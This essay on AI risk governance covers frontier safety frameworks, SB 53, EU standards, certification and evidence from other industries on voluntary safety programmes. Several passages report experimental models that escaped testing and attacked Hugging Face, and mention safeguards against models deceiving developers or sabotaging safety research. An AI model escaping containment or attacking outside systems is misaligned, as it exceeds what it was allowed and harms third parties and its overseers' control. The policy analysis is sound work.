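No law required AI developers to write their first frontier frameworks, and they could depart from them without penalty. In January 2026, a California law began requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Most voluntary standards gain force less directly, for instance when a court uses one to judge whether a company was careless, or when a customer refuses to buy from a supplier without a certificate.

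### Holding a company to its own text

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and how it incorporates national and international standards. The law doesn't set the thresholds or limit how much risk the developer may accept.

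A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can bring the case. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company that only just qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is far less for the leading developers, so bad publicity is probably the bigger deterrent.

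In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this level required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

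Ambiguous wording makes a law of this kind hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Most of the twelve frameworks they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development. A promise to consider pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a certain test score, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less. Developers can also weaken an existing framework, as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

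Outsiders can compare a framework with a published safety report, but they can't see what happened inside the company. The law partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. Employees who work on these risks can report a breach to the Attorney General, and the developer is not allowed to retaliate.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face. The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A month later, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Regulating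 the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Rewarding compliance with a legal defence

Texas gives companies a legal incentive to follow a recognised risk management framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it both substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework and discovers its own violation through an internal review.

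The defence is of limited use because the Texas act requires intent to discriminate, which unequal results alone do not prove. If the hotel chain used its shortlisting tool in Texas and unintentionally disadvantaged minority applicants, it probably would not have violated the act. Federal discrimination law would pose a greater risk to the chain, and the Texas defence doesn't apply there.

Colorado's original AI act went further by recognising both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which protects a defendant even if the accusation is factually correct. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block enforcement of the act on constitutional grounds. Colorado repealed and replaced the act the same year (Dhiman, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). Companies that had chosen a framework for the original defence could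 no longer count on that defence, so they lost much more than companies that had chosen one to find hazards.

### Accepting a standard as evidence of compliance

In the European Union, the AI Act gives developers a reason to follow voluntary documents. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a developer can use the code of practice to show that it meets them. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to persuade the regulator in some other way, so the main benefit of signing is predictability. But the code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because regulators must presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the law.

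No harmonised standard for AI risk management exists yet. The candidate, prEN 18228, is a draft and may still change. iTeh Standards' catalogue page for it, *AI Risk Management*, lists it as not yet harmonised. Even after publication, it will create no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

The rules that the draft is meant to support have also moved. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The current timetable, from iTeh Standards and Dhiman, is:

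| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | European standards bodies send prEN 18228 out for comment |
| 30 March 2027 | Planned publication of the standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers |

A company can start from the draft, but it may have to redo some of the work. If it waits for the final text, it will have about eight months before the first deadline, or less if publication is delayed.

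The draft addresses one of the main complaints about ISO/IEC 42001. Like Guide 51, it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it excludes risks to the organisation itself. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level. If the hotel chain's supplier sold its tool in Europe, it could follow the standard and still choose its own limit on lost places, although discrimination law would still apply.

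### Judging reasonable care in court

Courts often consider what other organisations in the same field do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that practice. Suppose the clinic's AI assistant tells a patient an outdated dose, and the clinic had never tested for this kind of error. Her lawyer could point out that Australian government guidance calls for testing before deployment. If the clinic had followed the guidance, its lawyer could cite it in the clinic's defence.

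Following common practice does not guarantee a successful defence, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Working radios would have allowed the crews to receive warning of the storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable.

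OpenAI has also appealed to what its competitors do. California sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This is a weak defence by the reasoning of the tugboat case, and it could even help the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

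California's case against OpenAI may depend on claims other than ordinary negligence. The state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A deception claim gives companies another reason to follow their published safety policies, because a company that advertises precautions can be liable for misleading people if it doesn't take them. The California Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

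Private groups are trying a similar route. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law leaves duties under other laws in place. In November 2026, four advocacy groups filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the court to order the companies to change their conduct.

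Lawsuits can also discourage honest assessment. A risk register that lists outdated doses as a known hazard, but lists no control for it, would help the injured patient's lawyer. A nervous manager might therefore leave the hazard out. The Texas defence, by contrast, encourages assessment because only a company that looked for the problem can use it.

### What a certificate tells a buyer

Many suppliers seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification because it helps them sell. A supplier with 200 customers would rather pass one audit than answer 200 questionnaires. According to Dhiman, accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years and come with annual follow-up audits.

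A certificate covers whether the organisation's management system met the standard, not whether any particular product is safe, accurate or lawful. It would give the hotel chain good evidence that its supplier has a process for assessing new versions, but no information about how often the tool shortlists minority applicants. The chain should also read the scope printed on the certificate, because a company can certify one division and leave out the one that builds the product. The statement of applicability would show which controls the supplier chose not to adopt.

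Public buyers can exert more pressure than a hotel chain because they spend more. Dhiman reports that US agencies increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, including in procurement, although nobody can issue a certificate for it. This gives companies that want government contracts a commercial reason to adopt a framework that no law requires them to follow.

Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging certified companies less. The discount would make financial sense only if those companies had fewer or smaller claims. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so insurers have had little time to find out whether they do.

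### When a government calls its request voluntary

The US federal government has put pressure on developers through a testing framework that it calls voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asked AI companies to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. The administration finalised the framework in early August, but an official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information found in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

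The order expressly imposes no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes this as licensing in practice.

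That description seems fair. A developer that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market will not treat the next request as optional. The arrangement may get models tested sooner than legislation would, but under a normal licensing law, the criteria would be public and a company would have grounds for appeal. The government may have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for the test. Those reasons do not apply to the basic rules, such as which models the framework covers and what happens when a model fails.

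### Australia's dropped guardrails

Australia considered binding rules but decided against them. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, alongside the ten voluntary ones. The two sets differed most in the tenth guardrail, which concerned engagement with stakeholders in the voluntary set but would have required a conformity assessment in the mandatory set, in which a company demonstrates that it has met the other guardrails.

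In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the proposed mandatory guardrails until the government had reviewed existing laws for gaps. That December, the government's National AI Plan dropped the guardrails, which would have required companies to prove that they had assessed their systems, and relied instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

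By then the National AI Centre had replaced the voluntary standard with its shorter guidance. Bloch, Guyot and Griffith report in *Governance doesn't stand still*, an article for the law firm Allens, that most businesses consulted wanted something simpler. The Centre was also responding to a 2025 survey that found a "saying-doing" gap, with more organisations agreeing with ethical standards for AI than putting them into practice. Simpler guidance will help a small company that doesn't know where to start, but it will do little to change a company that understands the guidance and would rather not spend the money.

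### Voluntary or binding?

The best argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows which rules work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and twelve co-authors, including Ziosi, call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Voluntary frameworks let companies try different methods, and legislators can later adopt the ones that succeed.

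Voluntary rules are also quicker to change than laws. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first duties for high-risk systems will begin 40 months later. But a company can drop an inconvenient promise just as quickly. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification.

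The main argument for binding rules is that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its promise to pause even if other companies did not. A rule that imposes the same delay on every developer removes most of that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

Voluntary standards also tend to attract companies that were already careful. Suppose ten companies sell similar products, and two of them cause half of all the harm. If those two refuse to adopt a standard and the other eight adopt it and cut the harm they cause by 80%, the total falls by only 40%. A customer or insurer might put pressure on the remaining two, but only if it can tell them apart from the others and has a reason to care about the people they harm.

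The case for leaving companies alone is therefore strongest when an organisation bears most of the losses itself, or when its customers can check the product and switch to another. It is weak for the retailer, because the applicants it rejected chose neither the software nor the risk tolerance. It is weaker still for a frontier developer whose mistakes could harm people in other countries.

Governments can let companies choose their methods and still make disclosure, incident reporting and outside verification compulsory. California's SB 53 requires some disclosure and incident reporting. For outside verification, it only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, so a developer could comply while using them very little. *Trust but Verify* argues that California needs better capacity to evaluate AI systems and more information about serious incidents. One of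 its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, but its recommendations would bring both companies more scrutiny. California could begin by broadening SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face even though the law was designed to collect evidence about dangerous models.

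## Do voluntary risk assessments get done, and do they reduce harm?

An organisation may promise to assess its AI systems and never do it, or complete an assessment that makes no one safer. The clinic, for example, could adopt the Australian guidance, fill in a risk register and still send patients outdated doses. Researchers have studied organisations' promises in some detail and their actions less thoroughly. Hardly anyone has measured whether voluntary assessments reduce harm from AI, so the best evidence comes from older voluntary schemes in the chemical industry, workplace safety and aviation.

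### What frontier developers promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve frontier developers in a study they revised in March 2026. Six other companies, including France's Mistral, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted them by importance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

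Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 51%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
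| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Almost no developer commits to looking for risks outside its preset categories. Eight of the twelve scored 0% on this and the other four scored 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. xAI gave a more quantitative threshold than most, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether it would accept a one in ten chance of such an event or only one in a million.

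Scores for independent oversight were also low. Nine developers scored 0% on having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. Seven scored 0% on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The study scores documents, so a developer with careful staff and a brief framework will score poorly. The scores can also overstate what a developer does. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also measure whether a provision exists, not its quality, so a developer can earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

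Some of the documents have since changed, including the Anthropic policy that scored 34%, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Rankings also depend heavily on what the assessor counts. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a separate project that looks at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

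### Whether developers do what they promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the largest test of whether AI companies do what they promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments, made in 2023 and 2024, into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, satisfied 13%.

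The companies did best on the promises that took the least effort to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and the average score for protecting models from theft was 17%. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got those points without making models that generate either.

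A company may have kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it, because most of the commitments did not require publication and security teams have good reasons to keep some of their methods private. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because it was unclear what promises such as "protecting children" required. Meta received the point for that promise because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

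A company could get a perfect score without having changed anything because of the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were closer to the commitments before they signed. If so, much of the 53% may reflect what the companies would have done anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent grades. For the July edition, a panel of seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators in six areas. The risk assessment area covers the tests that companies have run on their current models, not their stated intentions.

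| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Institute campaigns on AI risk. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the Institute's survey, which four of the nine did not. These two indicators reward agreement and cooperation with the Institute, but they can't explain an F in risk assessment because they belong to a different area.

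The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of strongly opposed views. The index also isn't fully independent of the SaferAI study, because its section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Similar results on safety frameworks shouldn't count as two separate findings.

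### What other organisations do

Most organisations that use AI are more like the clinic than like OpenAI, and the best figures on them come from Australia. The research company Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 executives for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), which the National AI Centre sponsored. On average, 78% agreed that their AI systems met a given ethical principle, such as safety or fairness, but only 29% had carried out the practice the researchers matched to it. For example, 82% said they designed their systems to be safe, but only 37% had done a safety risk assessment.

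A year later, the figures had hardly changed. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) gave 418 organisations an average score of 43 out of 100, one point lower than before. A third had done a safety risk assessment and 30% had assessed how their systems affected people, yet 51% were highly confident in their risk management, including regular impact assessments. So at least 21% were highly confident without having done an impact assessment. The gap was wider for human oversight, where 58% were highly confident but 23% had put specific oversight and control measures in place.

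In the 2025 results, organisations that used AI for riskier purposes, such as recruitment, scored 58 on average, against 34 for those with very low-risk uses. This is reassuring because it is roughly what triage is supposed to achieve. However, larger and more experienced organisations also scored higher, and they may simply use AI for more things.

There is no full 2026 edition, but Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports on nearly 250 organisations that have since scored themselves with an online version of the index. They averaged 44, similar to the earlier average. About 45% had a committee for AI risk or governance, but only 20% had robust processes to detect unintended consequences and emerging risks once a system was running. Fifth Quadrant takes the similar averages as a sign that 44 is a fair national figure. That seems too confident, because the later group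 contained many more organisations at both extremes, and organisations that choose to test their own AI governance are unlikely to be typical.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee that organisations will carry out assessments either. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study called *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. They could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

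### Has harm from AI fallen?

No published study seems to compare harm from AI at organisations that assess their risks with harm at similar organisations that don't. Wang and colleagues note that little evidence exists on whether voluntary or mandatory AI rules work better. Trials support some individual controls, such as the specific warnings that helped doctors reject bad advice from a chatbot. An assessment might lead a hospital to adopt such a warning, but the trial doesn't show how often that happens.

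The measures that come closest to showing whether harm fell are weak. The AI Safety Index's "current harms" area relies heavily on safety benchmarks, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". In Fifth Quadrant's 2025 Australian survey, 52% of organisations with AI standards said that the standards had increased their efficiency and reduced their risk. The survey combined both benefits in a single answer and did not count incidents, so a manager could have chosen that answer because paperwork had become easier.

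Simply comparing organisations that assess their AI with those that don't would be misleading because of selection effects, which are differences that existed before anyone did an assessment. Suppose clinics that assess their message assistants injure an average of 0.2 patients a year, compared with 0.5 for clinics that don't. The assessments may have prevented injuries, or the clinics that do them may have fewer injuries because their managers also hire more staff. The bias can also run the other way. If clinics start assessing their systems only after a patient has been hurt, assessments will be associated with more injuries even if they prevent some.

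A government could avoid this problem by using a lottery to choose which clinics receive help with an assessment. If clinics usually had 0.54 injuries each per year and assessment halved that rate, researchers would need about 90 clinics in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Such a trial would be large but feasible. A similar trial would not work for AI-assisted epidemics, because researchers hope to observe none in either group.

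### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The most studied voluntary safety programme is Responsible Care. American chemical companies started it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the main trade association had to accept codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and dealing with local communities. In a chapter on such codes, Jennifer Nash explains that trade associations impose them in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The public regards frontier AI companies in a similar way.

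King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the US government's register of toxic releases to follow chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compare companies in the programme with companies outside it. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, after accounting for differences in what the plants did. In its first decade, the programme had no independent checks and did not expel companies that ignored the codes. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

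*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on this work to discuss three problems with such programmes. Adverse selection occurs when the worst companies are keen to join because they gain the most from the reputation that membership brings. Moral hazard occurs when a company makes less effort after joining because it already has the benefit of membership. Free-riding occurs when a company stays outside the programme and benefits from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work. Under an AI standard, a careless developer could cause the first two problems by signing and the third by refusing to sign.

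In two papers from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the effects of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, on American plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants.

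This may be because the company and its neighbours bear these losses in different proportions. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, kills its workers and makes the news, while a slow release of toxic gas mostly affects people who live nearby and may never find out. Similarly, software outages hurt the retailer itself, while its career-break fault mostly affects other people.

The programme also shows why a company's own progress report is poor evidence. Emissions across all the plants in the 2013 pollution study fell by about 4% a year, which compounds to 34% over ten years. A member whose emissions ended up 16% above those of similar plants could still report a fall of 23%, which would look like a success without that comparison.

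Industry representatives replied that critics were describing an old version of the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council pointed to a modernised management system and a new mandatory security programme with "third-party verification". These changes dealt with a weakness, but they came more than a decade after the original programme began.

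### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

Management system certification, the model for ISO/IEC 42001, has a better record on workplace injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), studied OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001. They matched certification records with official injury data on American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about another 20% relative to similar uncertified workplaces.

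Buyers will overestimate how much certification reduces injuries if they ignore the finding that applicants were already safer than average. Suppose an average factory has 5 injuries a year and those that apply have 4. (These figures are invented.) A 20% reduction from certification brings the applicants down to 3.2. A buyer who compares that with the average of 5 will conclude that certification reduces injuries by 36%, nearly twice its real effect.

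Certification to ISO 9001, a quality management standard, had less effect on safety. In 2010, Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies with and without the certificate. Certified companies were somewhat more likely to report no injuries that qualified for compensation, but they found no evidence that the total cost of injuries changed. This is not surprising, because ISO 9001 is about consistent products, but ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could have the same limit.

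The strongest evidence on workplace safety concerns compulsory inspections. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which removes selection effects. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with those not chosen, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The larger effect of certificates doesn't mean that they work better than inspections, because factories that pay for a certificate want to improve, while the inspectors also visited workplaces that didn't.

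These results may not carry over to AI. American employers in most dangerous industries have to record injuries under standard definitions, so managers and researchers can tell when safety improves. The retailer has no such record of the applicants it wrongly rejected. An auditor can confirm that the retailer has a procedure for reviewing errors, but the procedure can't reduce errors no one detects.

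### Incident reporting in aviation

In December 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached the other airline.

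The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes voluntarily. An earlier version had failed to win their trust because the FAA ran it and could punish them. Since 1976, NASA has run the system and removed the names from the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

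People have since filed more than two million reports, and flying has become much safer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. Every American airline could use the system, so there was no comparison group. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. The number of reports doesn't show the system's effect either, because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots trust the system more.

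The case for incident reporting is therefore based more on how it works than on a measured effect. A report about a confusing instruction can reach every airline before the next crew hears it. The four cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic are a good example of what AI developers might share, since other companies' models also entered real systems during tests. But aviation's voluntary reports supplement compulsory accident investigations, pilot licensing and a regulator that can ground an aircraft. An AI reporting system without similar safeguards would be weaker than aviation's.

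### How an organisation can follow a process and stay just as dangerous

Surgical checklists are a clear example of a safety process whose benefits shrank as it spread. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals worldwide began using a short checklist before, during and after operations. Ontario then required its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of these hospitals, which reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

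Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. The hospitals also reported their own compliance. A checklist works by making people stop and talk to each other, but a completed form doesn't show whether they did, since a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is out of the room. The eight original hospitals, by contrast, had trained their teams and introduced the checklist with researchers watching.

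A risk assessment can fail in the same way. If the clinic's manager signs the contract for the message assistant before ordering an assessment, the assessor will struggle to recommend against it. If the manager asks each month how many systems have a completed register, staff will complete registers. They may copy the last one, change the name of the system, and leave in a sensible-looking control that nobody has installed. The Australian figures fit this pattern, because more than twice as many organisations have a committee as have a way to notice when a running system goes wrong. But they don't prove it, since a committee is also the natural thing to set up first.

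One way to check for this is to ask what the assessment changed. The clinic's assessment led it to fetch live prescriptions, and the hotel chain's led it to reject a new version of its shortlisting tool. If an organisation has completed 50 assessments without delaying, altering or cancelling anything, it is more likely that nobody with authority reads them than that it chose 50 safe systems.

### What the more successful programmes have in common

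In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that the programmes that work use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. They also have clear and impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. Responsible Care lacked clear and impartial checks during the years that King and Lenox studied. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care and called for a more effective approach.

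The other cases mostly support this list. OHSAS 18001 had outside auditors who could withhold a certificate. The FAA does not punish people who report an honest mistake through aviation's reporting system, but it can punish those who conceal one. Both programmes also deal with easily recognised events, such as a broken arm or an aircraft at the wrong height, which makes it harder for a company to argue that nothing happened. There are too few programmes to tell which of these features matters most.

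Developers face some outside pressure to follow voluntary AI standards but few impartial checks, though this may be changing for the largest developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's safeguards without checking whether the safeguards worked.

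### Is the field simply young?

Defenders of the developers reply that low scores should be expected in a new field. Aviation and nuclear power learned from decades of accidents, while the first frontier framework dates from 2023. Stelling and colleagues largely agree, describing their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and saying that the low scores may be natural at this stage. A developer may also have good reasons for vague wording, since the technology changes every few months and a precise promise can soon become pointless or even harmful.

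This reply is convincing for the scores on analysing and evaluating risks, where even a company that copied the best of every framework would get only 28%, which suggests that good methods don't exist yet. It is weak for the governance scores, where the same company would get 75% but the median developer gets 20%. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and AI developers could appoint them without any scientific breakthrough.

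Companies with less capable models have written down some practices that the leading developers lack. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. For instance, NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, and G42 promises annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues note that such promises may be easier to make for companies that are less likely to have to act on them.

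Between its December 2025 and July 2026 editions, the Future of Life Institute raised the overall grade of one company, Meta, and lowered those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek. This suggests that the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low grades, because grades should then rise as the field matures. But seven months is a short time, and the Institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, so part of the decline may come from changes in how it graded.
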